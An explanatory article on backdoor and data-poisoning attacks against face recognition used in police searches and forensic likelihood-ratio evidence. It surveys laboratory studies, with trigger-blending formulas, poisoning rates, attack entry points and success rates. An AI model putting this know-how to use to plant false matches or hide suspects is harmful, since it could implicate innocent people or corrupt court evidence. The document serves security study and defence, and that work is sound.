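# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on face recognition used as forensic evidence

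## How face recognition works in an investigation, and what an attacker can change

Face recognition software measures how alike two faces are by turning each photograph into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Police use it to identify unknown people in recordings. Some forensic experts also use it when they tell a court how strongly the evidence suggests that two images show the same person. The numbers come from a neural network, a program that learns from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can tamper with the examples or the finished network can therefore change what the software does. A backdoor is a hidden change that leaves the network working correctly on ordinary photographs but makes it err under a condition the attacker chooses, such as when someone wears a particular pair of glasses. Researchers have built backdoors into face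 recognition models in the laboratory, but no confirmed case in a police or forensic system is publicly known.

### From the camera to the police file

When a shop's camera records a burglary, an officer picks out a still that shows the intruder's face. In Britain, police can submit that still to the Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by forces across the country. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, it holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs, and police and other agencies run around 25,000 face searches on it each month. The still is called the probe, and the stored photographs are called the gallery.

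Most modern systems process the probe in the same order, which *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes as a chain of separate networks. A detector finds the face and outputs a box around it and a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised one well-known model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Systems that control access to a door or a phone add a liveness check, a network that looks for signs of a printed photograph or a replayed video, but this check is less necessary when a search starts from a recording.

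The feature extractor, a network, then turns the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in the models that Le Roux and colleagues tested). Training uses many labelled photographs of many people and penalises the extractor for placing images of the same person far apart or images of different people close together. After enough training, the extractor can also handle people who were never in the training set, which researchers call open-set recognition. In closed-set recognition, the model only chooses among the people it trained on, so it is of little use to a police force, whose gallery changes every day.

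The system then compares embeddings, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. A one-to-one comparison produces a single score, which is used to decide whether two images show the same person. A one-to-many search repeats the comparison against every photograph in the gallery.

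Suppose the burglar's still scores 0.83 against custody photograph A and 0.74 against photograph B. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.80, only A goes on the candidate list. If the threshold is 0.70, both do. The scores are not probabilities, so 0.83 does not mean there is an 83% chance that photograph A shows the burglar. Another vendor's software could give the same pair of images a very different score.

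Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the software then in use on the national database, with a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Searches that missed the right person (person in gallery) | Searches that returned at least one wrong person (person not in gallery) |
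|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

These are good photographs of volunteers, in focus and with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, so the software probably performs worse on a grainy still than the figures suggest. The figures also count errors per search, whereas the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. If every comparison carried the same independent chance of error, wrong candidates in 2.7% of searches would correspond to one false match in roughly 6.6 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs would turn up about three wrong people. Real chances vary a great deal from face to face, so this only illustrates the scale, but it shows how a rate that looks negligible for one pair of faces can still produce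 several wrong candidates in a large search.

Police do not always want the stricter setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects.

The software ranks its candidates by score, and a specially trained operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms one, the image goes to an investigating officer, who looks again and considers the rest of the evidence. The Home Office classes search results as intelligence, "not evidential", and tells investigators to corroborate them before acting.

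### Leads, alerts and comparisons for a court

The burglary search is the first of three uses of face recognition that people often confuse. It happens after the event and produces an investigative lead. A companion report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), on software from the vendor Idemia, describes a close variant in which officers photograph a person with a phone and search the picture on the spot. Both searches return a candidate list.

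The second use is live recognition, in which street cameras feed faces to software that compares each one with a watch list, a gallery that police draw up beforehand. The software raises an alert when a score passes the threshold. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the live, after-the-event and on-the-spot modes tested separately.

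The third use, forensic comparison, differs from the other two because there is already a suspect. An expert compares the recording with a known photograph of that person and reports to a court. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) explains that examiners still work mainly by eye, checking the shape and position of facial features, scars and moles. Experts can also use an automated system, but they must then translate its score into something a court can weigh. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes a shift in the field towards using the likelihood ratio for this purpose.

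The likelihood ratio states how much more probable a comparison score is if two images show one person than if they show two:

$$LR=\frac{p(\text{score}\mid\text{same person})}{p(\text{score}\mid\text{different people})}$$

To estimate the likelihood ratio, the expert collects pairs of images that resemble the case in resolution, lighting and pose, some of the same person and some of two different people, and runs them all through the software. Suppose 5% of the same-person pairs and 0.01% of the different-person pairs score within a narrow band around 0.83. The ratio is then 500. The odds that the suspect is the burglar also depend on how many other people could have been in the shop. If 10,000 others could equally well have been there, the odds are 500 to 10,000, or one to twenty, before any other evidence is considered. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*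 (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to video and fits the two distributions with logistic regression.

A likelihood ratio based on a similarity score has known weaknesses, even when the model has not been tampered with. The score measures how similar two faces are but ignores how common their shared features are, so the ratio loses what *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes as the "typicality" half of the calculation. Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, acknowledge that such a ratio can differ in size from the true one and can even favour the wrong side, but they defend it as a practical tool under reasonable assumptions. The words examiners use may also overstate the evidence. On one common scale, "strong support" means a ratio between 1,000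 and 10,000. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, calculated ratios from professional examiners' answers to 20 test comparisons, and the highest ratio for a pair showing the same person was only about 27.

This procedure has no obvious way to detect a backdoor. The expert's calibration pairs are ordinary photographs, on which a backdoored model works normally. If the attacker's condition raises the score for two different people to 0.95, which hardly any different-person pair in the calibration set reaches, the expert will calculate a very large ratio in good faith. This conclusion follows from how the ratio works, not from any experiment on casework.

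### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways of corrupting a model, either of which can produce a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the network's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training normally sets.

Data poisoning does not always create a backdoor. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, distinguishes attacks that degrade a model across the board from attacks that leave its overall accuracy intact. A developer can notice the first kind by testing the model on fresh data, but a backdoor passes that test because natural photographs almost never contain the attacker's signal.

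That signal, called the trigger, is a mark, object or feature in an image that sets off the backdoor. It can be a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole face. Le Roux and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which each affected pixel is a blend of the trigger and the original photograph. At full strength the trigger hides the original pixels, while at 30% the face stays visible underneath.

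A poisoned training set can teach a network to respond to a coloured square. Suppose an attacker adds the square to 50,000 photographs of many different people in a training set of one million, and relabels all 50,000 as the same person. The poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker has altered, is 5%. Training then penalises the extractor for placing those 50,000 faces apart. They have nothing in common except the square, so the extractor can most easily group them by responding to it. According to Le Roux and colleagues, the backdoor reserves a region of the embedding space for faces that carry the trigger.

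Researchers call this a poison-label attack, because the altered images carry a false label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on photographs that show the target person. Every label is then correct, so someone who checks names against faces will find nothing wrong. Other attacks have no visible trigger, and the backdoor responds to the faces of chosen people.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the attack just described, Le Roux and colleagues measure it as the false match rate on pairs of different people who both carry the trigger. A model can have a false match rate of perhaps one in a thousand on ordinary pairs and close to 100% on triggered pairs. A buyer who tests only ordinary pairs will not discover the higher rate.

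Two other attacks look similar to a backdoor from the outside but leave the model unchanged. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a sound model gets it wrong. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face, such as a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. Both happen after training, whereas a triggered backdoor requires control of both the training data and the later input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both.

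The two kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart in practice. Le Roux and colleagues also tested a printed mask pattern that makes an unaltered extractor produce similar embeddings for everyone who wears it. Two strangers wearing the mask can therefore match, as they could if they wore a trigger. An investigator who saw only the two photographs and the score would have to examine the model to tell which attack had happened.

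### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker's earliest opportunity is to change the training images or their labels. Developers often reuse existing datasets or collect images from the internet, and Berghoff and colleagues point out that even a trusted supplier cannot guarantee that nobody tampered with a dataset before it arrived. They also cite datasets in which as many as 30% of labels are wrong by accident. A modest number of deliberately false labels would be hard to find among that many errors.

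A developer who pays another company to train the model gives up more control, because the contractor handles the code as well as the data. That code includes the loss function, the rule that sets what training rewards and penalises. Some attacks need this extra control. In one variant that Le Roux and colleagues tried, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and adds a loss term that pulls triggered faces towards ordinary ones.

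An attacker can also supply the pretrained weights that a developer downloads. Training from scratch is expensive, so many teams adapt a published network, and whatever its maker put into it can remain in the adapted version. The software libraries around the model pose the same risk.

An attacker can also add a backdoor during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished network further on new data to suit a new camera or improve accuracy. Le Roux and colleagues made their backdoored extractors by fine-tuning clean ones. A model that passed every inspection on delivery could therefore acquire a backdoor in a later update, so an examiner would need the exact version that produced a disputed match.

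An attacker can target the detector or the liveness check instead of the extractor. Both are also neural networks, with their own training data and suppliers, and tests on complete systems have found that a backdoor in any one of the three can sometimes lead to a false match.

An attacker can also change the gallery, which leaves the networks unaltered. Many backdoors need a photograph containing the trigger on file. In a scenario studied by Le Roux and colleagues, an accomplice registers with an access system while wearing the trigger, and the attacker later wears the same thing to pass as the accomplice. This is harder in a custody suite. The custody-style photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's tests followed the police standard, with no hats, sunglasses or thick frames. The attacker would need either a trigger that a police photographer leaves in place or access to the stored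 files. Somebody with that access could swap two names without using a backdoor.

### A false match or a missed one

Kilany and Mahfouz divide attackers into those who want the system to mistake them for someone else and those who want it not to recognise them. In an investigation, the first group succeeds by causing a false match, which can implicate an innocent person, and the second by causing a missed match, which hides the person in the recording. There are no confirmed cases, so the possible motives are conjecture. A burglar might want the search to lead to a rival, and a corrupt official might want a pretext for an arrest. People with a custody record who plan to reoffend would want to stay off candidate lists, and an intelligence service might want the same for officers who travel under false names.

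Researchers have focused on two ways to cause a false match. An all-to-one attack makes any two people who carry the trigger match each other, so it can implicate someone only if the gallery contains a photograph of them with the trigger. A master-face attack aims to avoid this requirement by making one face with the trigger match many enrolled people whose photographs lack it. In a police search, this would add many wrong people to the candidate list and might push the right person off it.

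The operator still has to accept a false match, and may reject one from an all-to-one attack because the attack can pair two faces that look nothing alike. This review offers some protection, although arrests on wrong matches show that reviewers do not catch every error. It offers much less protection against a missed match, because the operator sees only the photographs that the software returned. A search that omits the right person looks the same as a search for somebody who was never in the gallery. In a forensic comparison, where the suspect is already known, an artificially low score would produce a likelihood ratio below 1 and count in a guilty defendant's favour.

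There is also less evidence on missed matches. Le Roux and colleagues exclude them from their study and measure only impersonation. An all-to-one backdoor might well also hide the person wearing the trigger, since it moves their face into the reserved region and so presumably away from their ordinary custody photograph, but the study's success rates do not measure that distance.

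## Experiments that plant a trigger in a face classifier

Most early experiments on triggers in face recognition attacked face classifiers, which are simpler than the models used in police searches. A face classifier does closed-set recognition, meaning it calculates a probability for each person in its training set and returns the name of the most probable one. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a target person and puts photographs of other people carrying the trigger in the training set under the target's name. If the attack works, the model returns the target's name for anyone who carries the trigger.

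### How a network learns the trigger

Attackers in these studies usually paste the trigger in digitally. Le Roux and colleagues write the operation as

$$x' = (1-M)\,x + a\,M\,T + (1-a)\,M\,x$$

Here *x* is the original photograph, *x'* is the altered one and *T* is a picture of the trigger, all the same size. The mask *M* is a grid that holds 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The opacity *a* lies between 0, where the trigger is invisible, and 1, where it hides what is underneath. The computer calculates the sum separately for each pixel.

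Suppose a grey pixel on someone's cheek has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the trigger has a brightness of 40 at that spot. Outside the mask, *M* is 0, so the last two terms are 0 and the pixel stays at 200. Inside the mask, *M* is 1 and the first term is 0. With an opacity of 0.3, the new value is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 152, which makes the cheek darker but still recognizable. An opacity of 1 would give 40, the trigger's own brightness, and an opacity of 0.02 would give 196.8, a change hardly anyone would notice.

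Ordinary training then teaches the classifier to associate the trigger with the target, much as in the earlier example of the coloured square. The face in a poisoned photograph does not match its label, so the classifier makes fewer errors on its training labels if it treats the trigger as strong evidence for the target. Clean photographs do not contain the trigger, so this rule adds nothing to their scores, and accuracy on them barely changes.

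Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed this method in *BadNets* using images of handwritten digits. They asked whether a single ordinary network could do the work of two, one that reads the digit and one that looks for the trigger. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner, which is dark in every ordinary image in the set. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and every network gave the attacker's chosen label on at least 99.91% of triggered images.

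*BadNets* then turns to road signs, which its network sorted into three types. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) traces neural network backdoors back to 2013 but dates their spread to *BadNets*. *BadNets* contains no faces, but most later experiments on faces follow its method of adding a mark and changing the label.

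### Patterns and glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues tried the idea on faces the same year, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and trained the DeepID network from scratch. Without poisoning, it correctly identified the person in 97.83% of the test images. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network or its training images and can only add a few pictures to the training set, as a dishonest member of the data collection team might.

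In their smallest attack, they added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data under somebody else's name. They repeated this ten times with different photographs, and each time the trained network gave the false name to every new noisy copy. This 100% success rate is weak evidence that the attack would work on surveillance images, because the test images were almost identical to the poisoned ones and surveillance images of the same person vary more.

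Their other attacks work on any face that carries the trigger. They used the same blending formula in different notation, with a mask that covered either the whole picture or an area shaped like a pair of glasses. They also varied the trigger's opacity between training and testing. An attacker may want a faint trigger in the training images, where someone on the developer's team might see it, and a stronger one later, when a camera has to pick it up.

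| Trigger | Opacity in training | Opacity in the test | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat over the whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83.0% |
| Cartoon cat over the whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 577 | 99.9% |
| Random dots over the whole image | 0.2 | 0.2 | 115 | 53.7% |
| Random dots over the whole image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | over 90% |
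| Black-framed glasses, large size | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7.25% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 97.1% and 98.0% in all of these tests, but black-framed glasses needed about ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Other pairs of glasses never set off the backdoor. All the glasses in the table are digital overlays. The researchers also tested real glasses, which gave less consistent results.

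The attacker needs only 57 poisoned images out of 600,000, or about one in 10,000, but the share of poisoned images under the target's own name is probably more important. The average person in this dataset has about 470 images, so adding 57 would make roughly a tenth of the target's images false. The poisoned images are therefore much easier to find by looking through that person's folder than by sampling the whole dataset at random.

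### A trigger made to fit a finished network

An attacker may have no access to the training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) started with VGG-Face, a trained face classifier that anyone can download, and used none of its original training photographs.

The researchers first chose a position and an outline for the trigger, such as a small logo. They picked a neuron, one of the network's internal units, that had strong connections to the layer before it. They then adjusted the colours inside the outline until the neuron responded strongly. In their example, its value rose from 0.1 to 10. The trigger therefore exploits a sensitivity the network already has, so retraining has less to change.

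They also generated training pictures from the network. Starting from an average face, they changed the pixels until the network identified it as a particular person with near certainty, and they repeated this for every person on the network's list. Most of the pictures look nothing like the person, but they work as training examples. They retrained the network on two versions of each picture, a plain one labeled with that person's name and one with the trigger added, labeled with the target's name. The retraining changed only the layers after the chosen neuron.

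In one test, the altered network identified 98.5% of triggered photographs from the original dataset as the target, and all of those from another collection. It correctly identified 71.4% of the clean photographs from the original dataset. Liu and colleagues also attacked networks for other tasks, including speech and age recognition, and the error rate on ordinary inputs rose by an average of 2.35 percentage points across all five networks. Chen and colleagues saw smaller losses in most of their tests. Someone with the original network could run both and might notice the difference, but a buyer with only the altered copy could not make that comparison.

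Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of altering the finished network, and both worked badly. First, they trained it further on outside faces with the trigger. The attack succeeded on 99% of outside faces but only 36% of faces from the original dataset, because the small changes in the weights could not outweigh what the network had already learned about those people. Second, they used an arbitrary logo as the trigger and strengthened the connections that responded to it. This attack succeeded 64% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 65%.

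### Expressions and makeup

Glasses make a poor trigger if a photographer asks people to take them off. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) therefore looked for triggers in the face itself.

The researchers began with filters from FaceApp, a phone app that can make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. These filters change between 78% and 88% of the image, whereas a sticker changes a small patch. The researchers trained a small network on ten celebrities, with roughly 250 to 550 photographs of each, and designed the backdoor so that only one chosen person could trigger it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate ranged from 58% for the makeup filter to 82% for the smile filter. At 15%, it ranged from 68% for the makeup filter to 95% for the younger-face filter. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% throughout.

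They also used natural expressions as triggers, again with ten people. With half of the training images poisoned, a real smile set off the backdoor in nine of the ten triggered test images (90%), and clean accuracy was 94%. With so few test images, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Narrowed eyes worked in seven cases out of ten at a poisoning rate of 33% and in six out of ten at 50%, a difference that is probably noise.

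An attacker is also very unlikely to control half of a large training set. A smile is a strange trigger, because people smile in ordinary photographs. Sarkar and colleagues used expressionless faces as their clean training images, but a buyer who tested the model on normal snapshots would probably set off the backdoor repeatedly and notice that something was wrong.

*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) had much more success with makeup. The researchers trained a separate network to copy a makeup style from one photograph to another and used it to poison face classifiers. They used two datasets, one of 62 people with 72 photographs each and the other of 270 people with 500 photographs each. They also ran older attacks on the same data, with a stated poisoning rate of 10% for every attack. The table gives averages over three common network designs.

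| Attack | Success, 62 people | Clean accuracy, 62 people | Success, 270 people | Clean accuracy, 270 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | – | 98.7% |
| Solid patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Blended pattern | 100.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Makeup | 96.0% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 23.6% | 80.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image (ISSBA) | 58.1% | 69.2% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
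| Wave pattern, correct labels (SIG) | 11.1% | 85.8% | 49.0% | 98.3% |
| Reflections, correct labels (Refool) | 25.0% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 98.3% |

A makeup trigger worked almost as well as an obvious patch and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. ISSBA, however, reduced clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both datasets, which any developer would notice. Warping the image worked only on the larger dataset, and Sun and colleagues attribute its failure on the smaller one to the small number of training images.

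They say that their attacker only needs to query the model and poison its data. In the full method, though, the attacker repeatedly fetches the partly trained model, uses it to improve the makeup and replaces the poisoned images during training. Someone who can add pictures to a dataset only once cannot do this, but they could use a simpler version with fixed makeup, which still reached 95.4% success on the smaller dataset and 99.7% on the larger. On the smaller dataset, this version's clean accuracy was about four points below that of an unpoisoned model, so the additional access mostly helped to conceal the attack.

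### Poisoned images with correct labels

Chen, Sarkar, Sun and their colleagues all labeled photographs with false names. A developer who opened the target's folder and found dozens of different people in purple sunglasses would know something was wrong. A clean-label attack leaves no such evidence because its photographs are correctly labeled. It works if the network learns to associate the trigger with the target and then identifies other people who carry the trigger as the target.

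Clean-label attacks are harder to achieve because the target's face is already enough to predict the label, so the network gains little by learning the trigger as well. Sun and colleagues tested two such attacks, SIG and Refool, on three networks and two datasets, and the success rate was below 70% in ten of the twelve combinations. But with the VGG-16 network and the larger dataset, SIG succeeded every time and Refool succeeded 99.35% of the time, so their conclusion that clean-label attacks are ineffective on face recognition models goes too far. The attacks may also have used fewer poisoned photographs, because one person's photographs make up only 1.6% of the smaller dataset and an attacker who marks only those cannot poison 10% of it.

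Even if the training images are correctly labelled, a visible trigger in them might give the attack away. Saha and colleagues removed the visible trigger in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) describes how their method applies to faces. Suppose Alice wants a model to mistake her for Bob. She takes a photograph of herself with a patch on it and runs it through a copy of the network to get its features, the internal numbers the network uses to assign a name. She then makes small changes to a photograph of Bob until its features are close to those of her patched photograph.

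The altered picture still looks like Bob, has the label "Bob" and shows no patch. Training on enough pictures like this teaches the network to associate Bob's name with the features of Alice wearing the patch. The network then identifies Alice as Bob when she wears the patch, but still recognises her as Alice when she doesn't. As with any clean-label attack, checking the labels won't reveal the poisoning. Looking for odd marks in the training pictures won't either, because the patch appears only in the later photograph of Alice.

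Alice needs to know roughly which features the network will use. She can find this out if the developer downloads a public network and retrains only its last layers, because the features then stay the same. A network trained from scratch develops its own features. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the hidden-trigger attack does not work on such networks, and they developed a version that does. Their attacker chooses the small changes so that training on the altered pictures pushes the weights in the same direction as training on openly mislabelled pictures that contain the trigger. They demonstrated the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and objects, so its success rate on faces could be quite different.

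Recent work still uses many of the older triggers. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) uses a dataset of 1,595 people and blends triggers into 500 training images at opacities between 0.2 and 0.4, much as Chen and colleagues did eight years earlier. The attacks succeeded 99.19% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images was 98.34%. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) list stickers, makeup and patterned masks as possible triggers. They describe the attacks as clean-label, but their illustration shows a poison-label attack, with photographs of the attacker in makeup filed under the target's name.

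### Why these success rates do not carry over to a police search

The attack success rates in these experiments measure how often the classifier gives a face with the trigger the target's name. A police search instead compares embeddings, and most people in the gallery were probably never in the training set. An attacker who labeled poisoned training photographs with a rival's name could not rely on that alone to make the search return the rival.

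A face classifier can also only name people on a fixed list, so it cannot correctly identify a stranger. Liu and colleagues gave the original VGG-Face network photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, neither of whom was in its training set. It returned the names of two other people, with confidences of 0.33 and 0.05. After they added the backdoor to the network and the trigger to the photographs, it identified both as the actor A.J. Buckley with high confidence, which shows that a stranger can set off this kind of backdoor.

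An attack can have a high success rate without changing the embeddings. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues downloaded VGG-Face and trained only its last layer on poisoned data. With sunglasses on 230 training images, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. The layers that turn a face into features had not changed, so a search that compared those features would have given the same results as before.

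The road-sign experiments give some reason to think that a backdoor can also affect the earlier layers. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network with no backdoor in its history lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when the trigger was present. The earlier layers had kept their response to the trigger, but it now caused scattered errors instead of one chosen answer. Researchers have to test models that compare people absent from the training data to find out whether an attacker can make two strangers' embeddings match.

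## Experiments with mislabelled or altered faces and no trigger

A wrong name on a training photograph can cause errors even if nobody wears a trigger. Large face datasets come mostly from the web and contain many wrong names by accident, so researchers have measured the effects of random mistakes fairly well. There is much less evidence about wrong names chosen by an attacker. Attackers can also alter the faces instead of the names, either in a stored face record that updates automatically or in photographs that someone else will later collect.

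### What a wrong name does to the embeddings

A feature extractor is usually trained with a temporary classifier that has one reference point in the embedding space for each name. Training moves each photograph's embedding towards the point for the name it is labelled with and away from the others.

Suppose a dataset contains 25 photographs of person B, 20 of them filed under B and five under A. If the network cannot tell the five from the twenty, it makes the smallest error by giving any face like B's an 80% probability of being B and a 20% probability of being A. In the simplest version of this training, the odds depend on the gap between two cosine similarities:

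$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A}=s\,(\cos_B-\cos_A)$$

cos<sub>B</sub> and cos<sub>A</sub> are the photograph's similarities to the reference points for B and A, and *s* is a fixed scale, often 64. Odds of four to one correspond to a gap of 0.022 between the two similarities. Without the false labels, training would keep widening the gap, which would reach 0.108 when the network assigned B a probability of 99.9%. Five misfiled photographs have therefore reduced the gap by about four fifths, and a new photograph of B may now score higher against a photograph of A.

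Real training is more complicated than the example. The widely used ArcFace method adds a margin that requires a wider gap, and a large network may memorise the five photographs as exceptions and leave B's other pictures where they were. The effect could also be stronger if all of B's photographs are under A's name, because no correctly labelled photographs counteract it and the network learns one name for two people. *DART* (2024) describes an attack of this kind on images of digits, which relabels every 7 in the training data as a 4. The model then classifies 7s as 4s, but its answers for other digits stay the same.

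The opposite mistake is to file one person under two names. Training then teaches the network to separate that person's own photographs, which could cause a missed match. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, looked for such cases in MS1MV3, a cleaned dataset of 5.2 million photographs under 93,431 names. They found 1,887 groups of names that each appeared to belong to a single person. These groups contained about 4% of all the names. Merging the duplicates and retraining raised average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.23%, which is within the variation between training runs. However, the network reached its original accuracy in about 22% fewer training steps with the merged data. Average accuracy cannot show whether the duplicates had made the network worse at recognising the people affected.

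### What random mistakes cost

In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong in the datasets then in use. They sorted samples by hand into right, wrong and doubtful, and concluded that datasets with more than a million photographs typically had over 30% noise. *WebFace260M* (2022) cites noise above 50% for MS-Celeb-1M, the web collection MS1MV3 was derived from, and above 30% for MegaFace, which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It estimates less than 10% for WebFace42M, its own automatically cleaned set of 42 million photographs.

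To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on each full dataset, on part of it before cleaning, and on the same part after people had removed the bad images. They tested whether the network ranked the right person first in a gallery of more than a million faces. The table gives results for the best of their three training methods.

| Training data | MS-Celeb-1M images | Right person first | MegaFace images | Right person first |
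|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 8.6 million | 73.99% | 4.7 million | 66.95% |
| Part, uncleaned | 3.7 million | 70.56% | 2.7 million | 63.12% |
| Same part, cleaned | 1.76 million | 73.53% | 1.5 million | 68.88% |

Cleaning removed about half the photographs and still improved the result by three to six percentage points. According to the abstract, noisy data requires "a few orders more samples" to match clean data, but this table suggests three to five times as many. The noise may do somewhat more harm than the table shows, because the cleaners answered a quick yes-or-no question about each face, which Wang and colleagues found in a separate test with volunteers to be the least accurate of three ways to check a label.

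They also added errors to a cleaner dataset of their own, replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of the labels or images. Giving a photograph the name of another person in the dataset (a label flip) did more harm than adding a photograph of an outsider. Extra clean data did not fully solve the problem. When they kept the number of correct photographs fixed and added up to five times as many flipped ones, accuracy stayed well below that of a network trained on the correct photographs alone.

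Small shares of wrong labels matter less in recent experiments. *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) reports that networks trained on clean labels mostly did better than networks trained with even 2% to 10% of labels wrong. In *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues randomly flipped labels in a dataset of about 12 million photographs and saw almost no difference when fewer than 10% were flipped.

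| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.37% | 98.7% |
| 2% | 94.32% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 94.21% | 89.7% |
| 10% | 93.45% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 90.76% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 72.01% | 40.1% |

The last column comes from a check that does not require a test set. For each photograph in a sample, the check counts how many of the ten nearest embeddings have the same name. This number falls quickly as labels go wrong, well before accuracy does. The same network trained on a clean set of only four million photographs reached 90.36%, slightly less than on the larger set with a fifth of the labels flipped.

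### Wrong names that an attacker chooses

At the 5% flip rate in the table, about 600,000 labels were false, but accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points. An attacker trying to make the network confuse two particular people might mislabel a few dozen photographs, and no ordinary accuracy test would detect a change that small. Berghoff and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on a single category, such as stop signs, which affect only a small part of the test set. The problem is worse in face recognition because the test set may not include either person.

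None of this shows that the attack would work. Random flips assign each person's photographs to many different names, so their effects partly cancel out, whereas the flips in a targeted attack would all pull in one direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say their random flips do not capture structured errors, such as confusion between people who look alike. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, treats random and targeted label flipping as separate attacks. There seems to be no published measurement of targeted flipping in a model that compares strangers.

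The closest experiment on faces is probably the 2017 one with five noisy copies of a misfiled photograph, but it used a classifier with a fixed list of people. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports label flipping against a classifier that separates real faces from computer-generated ones. An attacker had to flip more than 40% of the labels to do serious damage, whereas a trigger on 5% of the training faces was enough to make the classifier call every triggered face real. That result is weak evidence about whether label flipping can make a system confuse two chosen people, since the classifier had only two answers and the attack was meant to reduce its accuracy on all faces.

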